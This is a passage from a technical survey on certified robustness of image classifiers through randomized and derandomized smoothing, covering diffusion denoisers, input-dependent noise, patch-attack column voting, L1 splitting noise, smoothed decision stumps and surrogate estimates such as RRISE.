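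When f is an ensemble, a second rule combines the networks' outputs on each noisy copy. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) compares such rules. For networks trained on Gaussian noise, averaging their scores gave an average certified radius of 0.541, and voting gave 0.529. CERTIFY works with either rule, but its result applies only to the classifier that uses the same rule.

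### Adding a denoiser

An ordinary classifier fails on noisy copies, and retraining it may be expensive or impossible. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) leave the classifier unchanged and place a denoiser in front of it. Each noisy copy goes through the denoiser and then the classifier, and the smoothed classifier takes the usual vote over the resulting classes. The base network f is therefore the denoiser followed by the classifier. The certificate applies to the smoothed version of that pair and, as Salman and colleagues stress, "not the old pretrained classifier".

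The deployer can train the denoiser in two ways. One minimizes the squared difference between the denoised image and the clean original. The other, the paper's stability objective, trains the denoiser so that the classifier gives the denoised image the same class as it gives the clean image. This requires gradients from the classifier. If the deployer has no access to the classifier's internals, they can train the denoiser against other networks, and it still works fairly well.

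Salman and colleagues also applied the method to commercial image classification services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. A customer who does this does not control the weights of f, so if the provider updates its model, g changes and the customer may not find out.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, use an existing diffusion model as the denoiser. A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to remove noise at many different levels, each with its own timestep t. At timestep t, it expects the image multiplied by √α_t plus noise with standard deviation √(1 − α_t), where α_t is a known constant. Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image, so the two have to be matched:

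1. Find the timestep at which σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t, or equivalently α_t = 1/(1 + σ²).
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image and multiply the result by √α_t.
3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate.

Diffusion models usually take pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as 0 to 1. A σ of 0.5 on the usual 0-to-1 scale therefore becomes 1.0, which gives α_t = 0.5, and both the image and the noise are then multiplied by 0.71. Using 0.5 without converting it would give α_t = 0.8, the value for half as much noise. Any radius measured on the wider scale also has to be halved before it is compared with published results.

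The next table compares certified accuracy. The first four rows come from Salman and colleagues, who used a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10. "Hidden" means the denoiser was trained without access to the classifier's gradients.

| Base network | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 1.0 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 4% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
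| Denoiser and hidden classifier | 31% | 12% | 20% | 13% |
| Denoiser and known classifier | 33% | 14% | 41% | 19% |
| Noise-trained classifier | 52% | 39% | 45% | 21% |
| Diffusion model and large classifier | 71.1% | 54.3% | 63.0% | 32.1% |

The last row uses much larger classifiers trained on additional data, so the diffusion model does not account for the whole gain. Carlini and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 55.7% at radius 0.5 with a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning that classifier on denoised images raised the figure to 63.8% but also changed the weights, so the 63.8% applies to a different smoothed classifier.

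The advantage disappears at large radii. At radius 3.0 on ImageNet, the diffusion method reached 13.1% certified accuracy, while the best earlier method reached 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the denoiser invents content when the noise is heavy, sometimes including features of another class. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* addresses the mismatch between denoised images and the clean images used to train the classifier. It trains the classifier on the most difficult cases of this mismatch and reports higher certified accuracy than earlier diffusion-based methods.

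The number of denoising steps is also part of f. Image generators normally run a diffusion model many times, adding fresh noise after each step. Carlini and colleagues found that this produces sharper images whose details often don't match the original, and that classifiers do better after a single step. A sampler that adds no fresh noise did better still, raising the Wide-ResNet's accuracy on denoised copies at σ = 0.5 from 64% to 73%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

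A denoiser may also work at only one noise level. Carlini and colleagues trained one only at σ = 0.25, and a classifier applied to its output correctly labeled 79% of noisy copies at that level but only 16% at σ = 0.5. With a diffusion model trained the standard way, the figures were 86% and 72%. If an engineer raises σ but keeps a denoiser specialized for the old level, CERTIFY can still return valid certificates for the new g, but it will abstain on most images.

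### Choosing the noise level for each image

No single noise level suits every image. A small σ preserves accuracy near class boundaries, but it limits the certified radius of images far from them. A system could therefore use a function σ(x) to choose the noise level for each image. But a perturbation δ may change the choice. The certificate at x assumes that the noise around x + δ has the same spread as the noise around x, but the system would use σ(x + δ).

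In high dimensions, even a small difference between the two noise levels can invalidate the certificate. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the noise has a length of about 27.7 at σ = 0.5 and 24.9 at σ = 0.45, varying by only about 0.3 in each case. Suppose f returns B within 26.3 of x and A everywhere else. At σ = 0.5, f returns A on more than 99.99% of the noisy copies of x, so the usual formula gives a radius of about 1.9. If the system uses σ = 0.45 at a point right next to x, nearly all the noisy copies fall within 26.3 of x and the system returns B.

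Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, prove that this is the general pattern. When the two noise levels differ, the ratio of the two Gaussian densities is constant on spheres instead of planes. The region where the worst base network returns B is therefore the inside of a ball if the perturbed point has the smaller noise level, and the outside of a ball if it has the larger one, rather than a half-space.

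They also calculate how much the levels can differ. Let s be the noise level at the perturbed point divided by the level at x, with s below 1, and let d be the input dimension. No certificate based on p_A alone can cover the perturbed point, however close it is to x, if

ln(s²) + 1 − s² < 2 ln(1 − p_A)/d.

For p_A = 0.999, s must be at least 0.908 on MNIST, 0.953 on CIFAR-10 and 0.994 on ImageNet. If a CIFAR-10 image uses σ = 0.5, no point in its certified ball can use a noise level below about 0.477. A useful radius requires the noise levels to be even closer to each other.

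Súkeník and colleagues found that several earlier methods did not address this problem. Those methods searched for the best σ for each test image and then applied Cohen and colleagues' formula as if that σ were fixed everywhere. The resulting radius is valid for a classifier that uses the chosen σ for every input, but the system repeats the search for a perturbed image and may select a different σ. Some later methods store the σ of each certified region and reuse it for any query that falls inside. This gives valid certificates, but the answer to a query can depend on earlier queries.

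Súkeník and colleagues' own solution is to make σ(x) change slowly by bounding the rate r at which its logarithm can change per unit of distance. At distance R from x, the noise level then lies between σ(x)e^(−rR) and σ(x)e^(rR), and checking these two extremes is enough. In their experiments r was 0.01 or 0.02, so moving an image by 1.0 changed its noise level by at most about 2%. σ(x) grew with the image's average distance from its 20 nearest training images. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the method improved certified accuracy when the base noise level was 0.12 or 0.25, but generally lowered it at 0.5. Numerical problems prevented them from using the method on ImageNet.

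*Dual Randomized Smoothing* allows larger differences in noise level by requiring the level to be constant only near x. An estimator chooses σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. If it chooses the same σ at every point within R_σ of x, the system matches a smoothed classifier with a fixed σ inside that ball, so the ordinary certificate applies. Súkeník and colleagues' limit does not prevent this, because it concerns nearby points with different noise levels.

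The remaining task is to prove that the estimator's choice is constant. The paper does this by smoothing the estimator too, as ACES does with its selector, and treating the possible noise levels as classes. CERTIFY runs first on the estimator, at a fixed noise level (1.0 in the main experiments), and gives the chosen σ and the radius R_σ. It then runs on the classifier with that σ, and the system's certified radius is again the smaller of the two radii. Cohen and colleagues' original proof works equally well here because σ is constant inside the ball, so the method's flexibility doesn't depend on the Lipschitz continuity proof that the paper credits for it.

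The certificate is valid, but the gain in certified accuracy is modest. The table gives the paper's CIFAR-10 results with a diffusion denoiser and 10,000 copies per certificate.

| Noise level | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 0.25 | 87% | 57% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed, 0.5 | 73% | 49% | 38% | 20% | 0% |
| Fixed, 1.0 | 48% | 32% | 25% | 14% | 5% |
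| Chosen per image | 68% | 41% | 29% | 13% | 4% |
| Chosen per image, classifier fine-tuned | 71% | 45% | 34% | 18% | 7% |

The fixed-level figures are lower than those Carlini and colleagues reported for a similar setup, for example 57% instead of 63% at radius 0.5. Using fewer copies probably explains only part of this difference.

Even after fine-tuning, the system that chooses σ per image certifies fewer images than a fixed σ of 0.5 at every radius in the table up to 1.25, and on ImageNet up to 1.5. However, it can certify some images at radius 2.0, which a fixed σ of 0.5 cannot do with 10,000 copies. The paper mainly compares the system with an earlier method that also varies the noise level. The fine-tuned system certifies more images than that method at most radii, including 45% against 39% at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

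Limiting the list to 0.25 and 0.5 gives a more useful compromise. Without fine-tuning, it raises CIFAR-10 accuracy at radius zero to 78%, from 73% with a fixed σ of 0.5, and loses one to three points between radius 0.5 and 1.25. Certification takes 22.6 seconds per image, about 60% longer than the 14.1 seconds with a fixed level. Training the estimator also takes a lot of computation on large datasets, because it needs examples of which σ works best for each image. Producing them for ImageNet took 128 GPUs about 42 hours.

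## Computing the smoothed classifier exactly

A service has to estimate g by sampling because Gaussian noise can take infinitely many values. Derandomized smoothing uses noise with so few possible values that a computer can run f on every noisy copy. The service can then compute the vote shares exactly and run g itself instead of the sampled vote.

Computing g exactly removes the failure probability α and the abstentions that sampling causes. It also removes the errors sampling can make near the edge of the certified region, where g keeps its answer but a vote of 100 noisy copies may not. The passes that produce the answer also produce the certificate, so certifying a query requires no extra passes, though the certificate still covers only g.

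Ordinary smoothing noise produces far too many noisy copies of an image to check them all. Even if the noise could take only two values per coordinate, a CIFAR-10 image would have 2^3072, or about 10^925, noisy copies. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks that are robust by design, notes that the Gaussian-smoothed version of a black-box model has no closed form either. An exact method therefore needs a different kind of noise or a simpler base classifier.

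### Patch attacks and column voting

In a patch attack, the adversary can change every pixel inside a small square, anywhere in the image, to any value. This models a sticker on a stop sign. L2 certificates are little help against such patches. A 5×5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image covers 75 colour values, so the L2 length of the change can reach √75 ≈ 8.7, while the largest certified radius in the earlier worked example was 1.9.

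Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, replace the noise with a choice of which part of the image to keep. For an image 32 pixels wide and bands 4 pixels wide, the method works as follows:

1. Keep 4 adjacent columns and replace every other pixel with a null value that differs from all real colours.
2. Run f on the result and record its vote.
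3. Repeat this for all 32 positions of the band. A band that runs past the right edge continues at the left edge.
4. Return the class with the most votes. In a tie, return the class that comes first in a fixed order.

Suppose a patch 5 pixels wide covers columns 10 to 14. It touches the bands that start at columns 7 to 14, which is 8 of the 32. The other 24 bands contain no altered pixels, so f receives the same input for each of them and votes the same way. In general, a patch of width m touches m + s − 1 bands of width s.

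In the worst case, the adversary moves 8 votes from the leading class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 16. A lead of more than 16 votes is therefore safe against any 5×5 patch in any position. A vote of 25 to 7 can fall only to 17 to 15. A vote of 24 to 8 can become a tie, so it is safe only if the leading class wins ties, and a vote of 23 to 9 can change the answer. The bound does not depend on the patch's height, so the same certificate covers a five-column strip running from top to bottom.

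Exact counts also make the condition for a certificate less strict. Suppose class A gets 20 votes and four other classes get 3 each. A leads by 17, which is enough to certify its win. CERTIFY bounds only A's share, so its worst case is that the other 12 votes all go to one rival. A's lead would then be 8, which is too small for a certificate.

The next table compares column voting with an earlier defence by Chiang and colleagues, which uses interval bounds, a form of network verification. Each cell gives certified accuracy, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets.

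| Dataset and patch | Column voting | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5×5 | 52.4% (96.5%) | 60.4% (92.0%) |
| CIFAR-10, 5×5 | 57.6% (83.8%) | 30.3% (47.8%) |
| ImageNet, 42×42 | 13.9% (44.6%) | not reported |

The interval figures apply to the network run once on the whole image, while the column-voting figures apply to the smoothed classifier g. Someone who wants to run a single network on CIFAR-10 with a certificate against patches can therefore claim 30.3% from this table, but not 57.6%.

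Levine and Feizi also tested a sampled version of the same method, which certified 50.4% of CIFAR-10 validation images, compared with 57.4% for exact voting, each with its best band width. The sampled version made 10,000 random draws to estimate each vote share, although only 32 different copies exist. With that many draws, the estimate is off by about one percentage point, so most of the loss probably comes from assigning all the remaining votes to one rival class.

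Exact counting also lets f abstain on a band or vote for several classes, depending on which class scores exceed a threshold. This raised certified accuracy on MNIST validation images from 22.2% to 53.2%, probably because many bands of a digit image are entirely black and would otherwise produce arbitrary votes. On CIFAR-10 it added less than one percentage point.

Square blocks can replace the bands, but a 32 by 32 image has 1,024 block positions. The best block size certified 56.1% of CIFAR-10 validation images, against 58.1% for bands, and took about 28 times as long.

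### Running f on the whole image

Running f once on the complete image would take one pass instead of 32, but the guarantee would no longer hold. A single pass on the whole image is equivalent to using a band 32 pixels wide, and every such band contains the patch, so the adversary can influence the only vote.

A small change to f shows that the certificate places no limit on f's output for inputs without null pixels. Let f behave as before on any input that contains null pixels. On any other input, let it return "cat" if the top-left pixel is pure white and the correct class otherwise. Each banded copy has 28 null columns, so none of the 32 votes changes and the certified accuracy is still 57.6%. But an adversary can make f return "cat" for any image by changing one pixel. In the Gaussian counterexample, a noisy copy had a probability of about 10^−2846 of landing where f was wrong, while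 here the probability that a banded copy lands where f was changed is exactly zero.

Ordinary networks are vulnerable to patches. Levine and Feizi cite an attack that reduced ImageNet accuracy to 0% with a 42×42 patch covering about 2% of the image. In their own CIFAR-10 test, column voting was much more robust to patches than an ordinary ResNet-18. They trained the ResNet-18 on whole images, so the test does not measure how an f trained on bands would perform on whole images.

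The guarantee also does not hold if the adversary changes pixels outside a single patch. Slight changes to every pixel alter all 32 bands. Under such an attack, column voting was somewhat less accurate than the undefended network.

A lead of more than 16 votes on an image that may already contain a patch also covers the original, as with an L2 certificate computed on a received image. The adversary can prevent this by reducing the lead. A patch may change a 25 to 7 vote on the original to 17 to 15, which still gives the right answer but can no longer be certified.

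### Patch defences after column voting

*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) uses vision transformers as the base network for this kind of voting. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) says this combination gives much better certified robustness with less computation and no substantial loss of ordinary accuracy. The 2021 paper also compares derandomized smoothing with PatchGuard, a faster defence that certifies more images. PatchGuard's guarantee is for one chosen patch size and no longer applies if the patch is even slightly larger. With column voting, a larger patch only raises the required lead. A 9×9 patch on CIFAR-10 requires a lead of 24 votes, and Levine and Feizi still report high certified accuracy at that size.

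Exact voting is still in use. *MRCert* (2026), a paper on certifying images that an adversary has already patched, uses a column-voting defence with 19-pixel bands as one of its two baselines. On an image 224 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch touches 50 of those bands, so if every band position votes, the patch cannot overturn a lead of more than 100 votes. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) extends vote counting to a weaker guarantee, that the true class stays among the k classes with the most votes, because certified accuracy for the top class alone can be low. In one experiment it cites, PatchGuard certified only 47.6% of the ImageNet images it classified correctly.

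The main competitor is masking, which covers different parts of the image so that at least one mask hides the patch completely. *CertMask* (2025) reports 75.5% robust accuracy and 84.5% clean accuracy with a vision transformer, against patches covering 2% of the image. The best earlier transformer defence it lists reached 64.9% robust and 82.4% clean accuracy. These figures are not directly comparable with the 13.9% above, because a 42×42 patch covers about 3.5% of a standard 224-pixel image and Levine and Feizi used an older network. Masking also certifies a procedure that combines many runs of a network, so a single run on the unmasked image has no certificate either.

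Other defences guarantee only that the system will detect a harmful patch, not that it will recover the right class. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports such a guarantee for 70.1% of ImageNet images with a vision transformer and a 32-pixel patch. Anyone who deploys such a defence needs a plan for handling its alarms.

### L1 perturbations and one shared offset

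The L1 length of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates. It suits an adversary whose total change is limited but who can make a few large changes or many small ones. Yang and colleagues certified L1 robustness by adding independent uniform noise to each coordinate and sampling 100,000 noisy copies. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) replaces this with a method called splitting noise, which needs no sampling.

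For each pixel value x_i between 0 and 1, the method picks a threshold s_i uniformly at random between 0 and 2λ, where λ sets the amount of noise. If λ is at least one half, the threshold cuts the range from 0 to 1 into at most two parts, and the method replaces x_i with the midpoint of the part that contains it. For example, a value of 0.3 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.25. A threshold above 1 does not cut the range, so every value becomes 0.5.

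Suppose an adversary changes this pixel from 0.3 to 0.4. The noisy copy changes only if the threshold lies between those two values, which has probability 0.1/(2λ). Adding up over all pixels, the probability that a perturbation δ changes the noisy copy at all is at most

‖δ‖₁ / (2λ).

Each class's vote share can therefore change by at most this amount. In the worst case the leader loses it and the runner-up gains it, so g keeps its answer as long as ‖δ‖₁ is below

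R = λ(p_A − p_B).

The probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. The thresholds therefore do not have to be independent either. Levine and Feizi draw a single random offset s_base and set

s_i = (s_base + v_i) mod 2λ,

where v is a fixed vector stored with the classifier. Each threshold is still uniform, but all the randomness is now in one number.

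Image files store each value as one of 256 levels, which are 1/255 apart. Only the gap that contains the threshold matters, so s_base needs only 2λ × 255 values, and g's vote shares become a finite sum over that many copies. With λ = 1 there are 510 copies. Suppose A gets 408 votes and the runner-up B gets 51, so R = 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Changing one pixel value by one level alters exactly one of the 510 copies. After 178 changes, the vote is at worst 230 to 229 and A still wins, but after 179, A may lose. This agrees with the formula, since 0.7 × 255 = 178.5.

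Unlike storing the noise vectors for a sampled vote, storing v is safe even if the adversary knows it, because the bound holds for every choice of v and g uses all the values of s_base. The service has to use the same v every time, since v is part of the definition of g. Levine and Feizi tried three random seeds for v on CIFAR-10, and the best certified accuracy at each radius differed by at most 0.65 points. Setting all the thresholds equal would also be valid, but with λ = 1 half of the copies would then be uniformly grey.

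Sharing the randomness across coordinates does not work for additive noise. Suppose f returns 1 when the first coordinate exceeds the second by more than 0.4, and 0 otherwise. Adding the same number to both coordinates never changes f's answer, so every noisy copy of (0.8, 0.2) gives 1 and every noisy copy of (0.6, 0.4) gives 0. The vote share for class 1 falls from 100% to 0% between two points whose L1 distance is only 0.4. With independent uniform noise of up to 0.5 in either direction, it could have changed by at most 40 percentage points.

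The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Each figure is for the noise level and training method that did best at that radius. The sampled figures come from Levine and Feizi's reproduction of Yang and colleagues' method.

| L1 radius | Uniform noise, sampled | Splitting noise, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| 1.0 | 60.4% | 63.1% |
| 2.0 | 47.1% | 51.3% |
| 3.0 | 38.6% | 42.7% |
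| 4.0 | 27.1% | 36.5% |

Only part of the gain comes from exact computation. Levine and Feizi also tested a sampled version of splitting noise with independent thresholds. At medium noise levels, this version performed about as well as uniform noise, which suggests that the exact method's advantage there comes from removing sampling error. At high noise levels, most of the advantage came from the form of the noise. Uniform noise then produces a wide range of values that contain no information about the original pixel, and f has to learn to ignore all of them, whereas with splitting noise it only has to ignore the value 0.5.

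The exact method is also faster. At the highest noise level tested, it needs 3,091 evaluations and takes 0.41 seconds per image, while sampling takes 13.44 seconds. Its certificate covers only inputs whose values lie on the 256 levels. Any image an adversary submits as an ordinary file meets this condition.

### Decision stumps

Simple base classifiers allow exact smoothing even with Gaussian noise, as the earlier formula for two-class linear networks shows. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) does this for ensembles of decision stumps, a model common on tabular data. A decision stump compares one feature with a threshold and returns one of two scores. The ensemble averages the scores of many stumps, and f returns class 1 if the average exceeds one half and class 0 otherwise.

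For example, f might average two stumps, each with its threshold at zero. The first returns 0.9 if feature 1 is positive and 0.3 if not. The second returns 0.8 if feature 2 is positive and 0.2 if not. The average is 0.85 if both features are positive, 0.55 if only one is, and 0.25 if neither is, so f returns class 0 only in the last case. At the input (1, 0.5) with σ = 1, noise makes the first feature negative with probability 0.159 and the second with probability 0.309. Both are negative with probability 0.049, so p_A is 0.951 and the certified radius is Φ⁻¹(0.951) ≈ 1.66.

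In the same example, moving the input to (0, 0), a distance of 1.12, changes f's output to class 0, but g still returns class 1 with a vote share of 75%. The exact certificate of 1.66 therefore holds for g but not for f.

With hundreds of features, listing every combination would take exponential time. Horváth and colleagues avoid this in four steps:

1. Group the stumps by feature, so that each group's score depends on one feature only. Because the noise is independent across features, so are the groups' scores.
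2. For each group, compute the probability of every possible score from the Gaussian distribution function.
3. Add the groups one at a time, keeping a table of the probability of each running total.
4. Read p_A from the final table and compute the radius.

The table stays small because the method first rounds each stump's scores to a grid, typically with 100 steps. The result is exact for the rounded ensemble. Processing about 2,000 MNIST images with more than 500 stumps took 1.2 seconds. On another MNIST task, the average certified radius was 33.1% larger than with 100,000 samples, because exact probabilities remove the limit that sample size puts on the radius.

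When distinguishing the digits 2 from 6, the smoothed ensemble reached 89.6% certified accuracy at L2 radius 0.8. The best earlier method for stumps, by Wang and colleagues, reached 23.0%. That method bounds how much a perturbation can change the ensemble's own score, so its result applies to an unsmoothed ensemble. The 89.6% is for the smoothed version of a differently trained ensemble, so the gap reflects a change of classifier as well as a better certificate.

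The method also handles categorical features, such as a person's occupation, for which Gaussian noise makes no sense. It calculates how much a change to each categorical feature could move the score, adds up the largest effects and shifts the score distribution by that amount. On the Adult census dataset, certified accuracy (averaged over the two classes) was 68.1% at L2 radius 0.5 for the numerical features. It fell to 53.9% if the adversary could also change one categorical feature. A model without categorical features reached 42.4%.

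Horváth and colleagues tested only two-class problems. Their method extends to single decision trees but not to arbitrary ensembles of them.

### Choosing an exact method

| Method and dataset | Change covered | Evaluations of f per input | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column voting, CIFAR-10 | One 5×5 patch | 32 | 57.6% | 83.8% |
| Column voting, ImageNet | One 42×42 patch | 224 at the standard width | 13.9% | 44.6% |
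| Splitting noise, CIFAR-10 | L1 length up to 1.0 | 1,104 | 63.1% | 77.9% |
| Splitting noise, CIFAR-10 | L1 length up to 4.0 | 3,091 | 36.5% | 55.0% |
| Smoothed stumps, MNIST 2 or 6 | L2 length below 0.8 | None, one table instead | 89.6% | 96.3% |

On CIFAR-10, column voting needs fewer evaluations than even a 100-copy vote, so a service can afford to certify every query.

The accuracies in the table can't be used to rank the methods, because each method covers a different threat. A certificate for L1 length 4.0 allows four colour values to change completely, but if the adversary spreads the change evenly over all 3072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, the certificate covers an L2 length of only 4/√3072 ≈ 0.07. A deployer should choose the method based on the threat they expect.

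There is still no practical exact method for deep networks under L2 perturbations, the case most of the smoothing literature addresses. Levine and Feizi left open whether splitting noise can be extended to other norms. They describe a deterministic L2 method by Kao, Ko and Lu whose running time grows exponentially with the dimension. It smooths only a low-dimensional layer inside the network, and a Lipschitz bound for the earlier layers has to come from another source. Kao, Ko and Lu thought it unlikely to scale to ImageNet. All the voting and masking papers from 2025 and 2026 discussed above concern patches. A deployer who needs an L2 certificate for an ordinary deep network therefore has to keep sampling or accept an approximation of g that takes less computation.

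## Replacing the samples with a cheaper estimate

A surrogate estimates g's class probabilities from one or a few passes through a network, which avoids most of the computation that sampling requires. Exact sums give g's true vote shares, and the Clopper–Pearson bound in CERTIFY allows for sampling error, but neither accounts for a surrogate's error. A radius computed from a surrogate's output therefore applies to g only if someone has bounded that error.

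### How an approximation error changes the certificate

Let q_A be the surrogate's estimate of p_A, and let σ = 0.5. If q_A is 0.99, the formula σΦ⁻¹(q_A) gives a radius of 1.16. If the true p_A is 0.90, the radius should be only 0.64. If p_A is 0.40, the formula gives no certificate, and g may return another class at x itself.

Now suppose someone proves that q_A is within η of the true share at x. Then p_A is at least q_A − η, and g keeps its answer within

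σΦ⁻¹(q_A − η).

For q_A = 0.95 and η = 0.05, this radius is 0.64. It covers g, but the service runs the surrogate, which may change its answer inside that radius. To cover the surrogate too, the error bound has to hold at every point of the ball. A's true share must also stay above ½ + η, so that the surrogate's estimate stays above one half. The radius is then

σ(Φ⁻¹(q_A − η) − Φ⁻¹(½ + η)),

or 0.58 in the example.

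A surrogate that imitates g well on ordinary images may still be easy to attack. Averaging over noise limits how quickly g's vote shares can change as the input changes. A network trained to approximate those shares has no such limit, so a tiny change to the input can sharply change its estimates.

Three questions therefore help in judging any surrogate:

- Which function supplies the label?
- Which function supplies the radius?
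- What proof connects them?

CERTIFY computes both the label and the radius from f's votes on noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues' theorem and the Clopper–Pearson bound connect those votes to g.

### Networks trained to imitate the smoothed classifier

In *Deterministic Gaussian Averaged Neural Networks*, Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020) train a network whose single output on a clean image approximates the Gaussian average. Their method relies on an equivalence between Gaussian averaging and training with a particular regularized loss.

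Penalizing steep slopes can imitate averaging over Gaussian noise. For example, averaging the wave sin(kx) over noise with standard deviation σ multiplies it by exp(−σ²k²/2). Fitting a function to the same wave by minimizing the squared error plus σ²/2 times the function's squared slope gives the wave multiplied by 1/(1 + σ²k²/2). The two factors are 0.88 and 0.89 for a gentle wave with σk = 0.5, and 0.14 and 0.33 for a steeper wave with σk = 2. Repeating the fit in five smaller steps lowers the steeper wave's second factor from 0.33 to 0.19.

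In this approach, the trained network produces both the label and the numbers used to compute the radius. The network is equivalent to the smoothed classifier only if training reaches the ideal solution, and real training stops an unknown distance from it. Without a bound on that distance, a radius computed from the network's output is an estimate.

In *Accelerated Smoothing*, Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024) train their surrogate on actual votes. They run f on many noisy copies of each training image, store the class counts, and train a second network to predict those counts from the clean image. The training loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The second network again supplies both the label and the radius. A Clopper–Pearson bound computed from predicted counts does not have its usual confidence guarantee, because the bound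 assumes that the counts come from real samples.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, which proposes a rival method, describes this approach as lacking formal guarantees. It also compares Accelerated Smoothing with sampling on CIFAR-10, at σ = 0.5 with noise training. Accelerated Smoothing took 0.4 seconds per image and sampling took 9.8 seconds, although computing the training targets had taken 180 to 190 hours. At radius 1.0, certified accuracy was 30.4% with Accelerated Smoothing and 21.8% with sampling.

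The higher figure is a warning sign. With 100,000 copies, sampling error lowers the radius by only about 0.01 at this point, which could account for perhaps half a percentage point of the gap. If both methods used the same base network, the surrogate must have failed to reproduce g on some images, either by overestimating p_A or by returning the right class where g does not.

### RRISE and calibration

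*RRISE* also trains a network on stored votes, but it then measures the network's errors and allows for them:

1. Run f on 10,000 noisy copies of each training image and store the share of votes for each class.
2. Make a copy of f and train its last layer to output those shares from the clean image. This copy is the surrogate.
3. Take a separate set of calibration images. For each one, compare q_A with a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the true vote share of the class the surrogate chose.
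4. Choose an offset t large enough to cover the surrogate's overestimate on a set proportion of the calibration images.
5. For a new image, run the surrogate once. If q_A − t is above one half, return its class with the radius σΦ⁻¹(q_A − t).

Choosing t this way is a form of conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound future ones. It assumes that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If so, an offset that covers 75% of past errors will also cover the error on a new image about 75% of the time.

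The label comes from the surrogate, but the radius applies to g. If the offset t is at least as large as the surrogate's error, A's true share of the votes is at least q_A − t. When this bound is above one half, A has a majority, so g also returns A. A positive radius therefore guarantees, at the chosen confidence level, that the surrogate and g return the same label at x and that g returns this label throughout the ball.

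That confidence level is low in the main experiments, which allow a total failure probability of 25%, compared with the 0.1% that Cohen and colleagues used. With 1,000 calibration images, t is the 752nd smallest error. A failure probability of 1% would require the 992nd smallest, so a few images with large errors could make t much larger. Raising the confidence level has less effect on sampling. With 10,000 copies and a nearly even vote, reducing the failure probability from 25% to 0.1% lowers the bound on p_A by only about 0.012.

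The 25% is also an average over all images, not just the certified ones. On Tiny ImageNet, RRISE correctly classifies and certifies 27.43% of images, so the guarantee alone would allow almost as many failures as correct certificates. A failure means the bound on p_A is too high, but the label may still be correct.

RRISE's certified accuracy at radius zero is very close to that of sampling with 10,000 copies at the same 25% failure level.

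| Dataset | Sampling | RRISE | Accelerated Smoothing, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.88% | 70.26% | 72.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.75% | 33.91% | 17.76% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 27.98% | 27.43% | 22.37% |

The last column comes from RRISE's rerun of Accelerated Smoothing, with RRISE's calibration added. RRISE attributes the drop on the harder datasets to bias that the Jensen–Shannon loss introduces into training.

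RRISE and sampling may certify different images even when their totals are similar. On CIFAR-100, RRISE gave 24.16% of images a lower bound on p_A between 0.5 and 0.75, compared with 19.67% for sampling. RRISE's accuracy in that range was also 6.31 points higher.

RRISE saves computation only over many queries. Producing the stored votes for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes 500 million passes, so RRISE takes less computation than sampling 10,000 copies per query only after about 50,000 queries.

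### An adversary can attack the surrogate

CERTIFY's guarantee holds for any image it receives, including one an adversary has chosen, while RRISE's holds only on average over images like those in the calibration set. The paper lists changes in the input distribution as a limitation, and an adversary who perturbs images causes such a change.

Suppose σ = 0.25, t = 0.05 and the surrogate returns A at a clean image x with q_A = 0.95. The certified radius is 0.32. An adversary moves the image by 0.1 to a point x′ where the surrogate returns B, again with probability 0.95. RRISE gives a radius of 0.32 for B at x′. But x′ lies inside the first ball, where g should return A, so at least one of the two certificates is false. This doesn't violate the calibration guarantee, because x′ did not come from the same distribution as the calibration images.

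The surrogate takes a clean image and adds no noise, so an adversary can attack it like any other network. Even if g gives the same answer everywhere within 0.32 of x, the service returns the surrogate's answer. It is safer to use RRISE to estimate how robust g is on a collection of unaltered images, and PREDICT to answer queries.

### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, step by step

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (LBS) takes a different approach, calculating how noise would affect the network instead of training a surrogate on votes. It treats f as a feature extractor φ followed by a last layer with weights W, which turns the features into one score per class. For each image, the method works as follows:

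1. Run φ once on the clean image and compute its Jacobian J, the matrix of its slopes at x.
2. Approximate the features of a noisy copy by a straight line, φ(x + ε) ≈ φ(x) + Jε.
3. Treat the scores as Gaussian. Their means are the scores of the clean image. Their variances combine the input noise, carried through J, with an estimate of the uncertainty in W.
4. Fit a Dirichlet distribution to the result. A draw from this distribution is a list of class probabilities that add up to 1.
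5. Draw 100,000 lists and count how often the leading class A has the largest probability.
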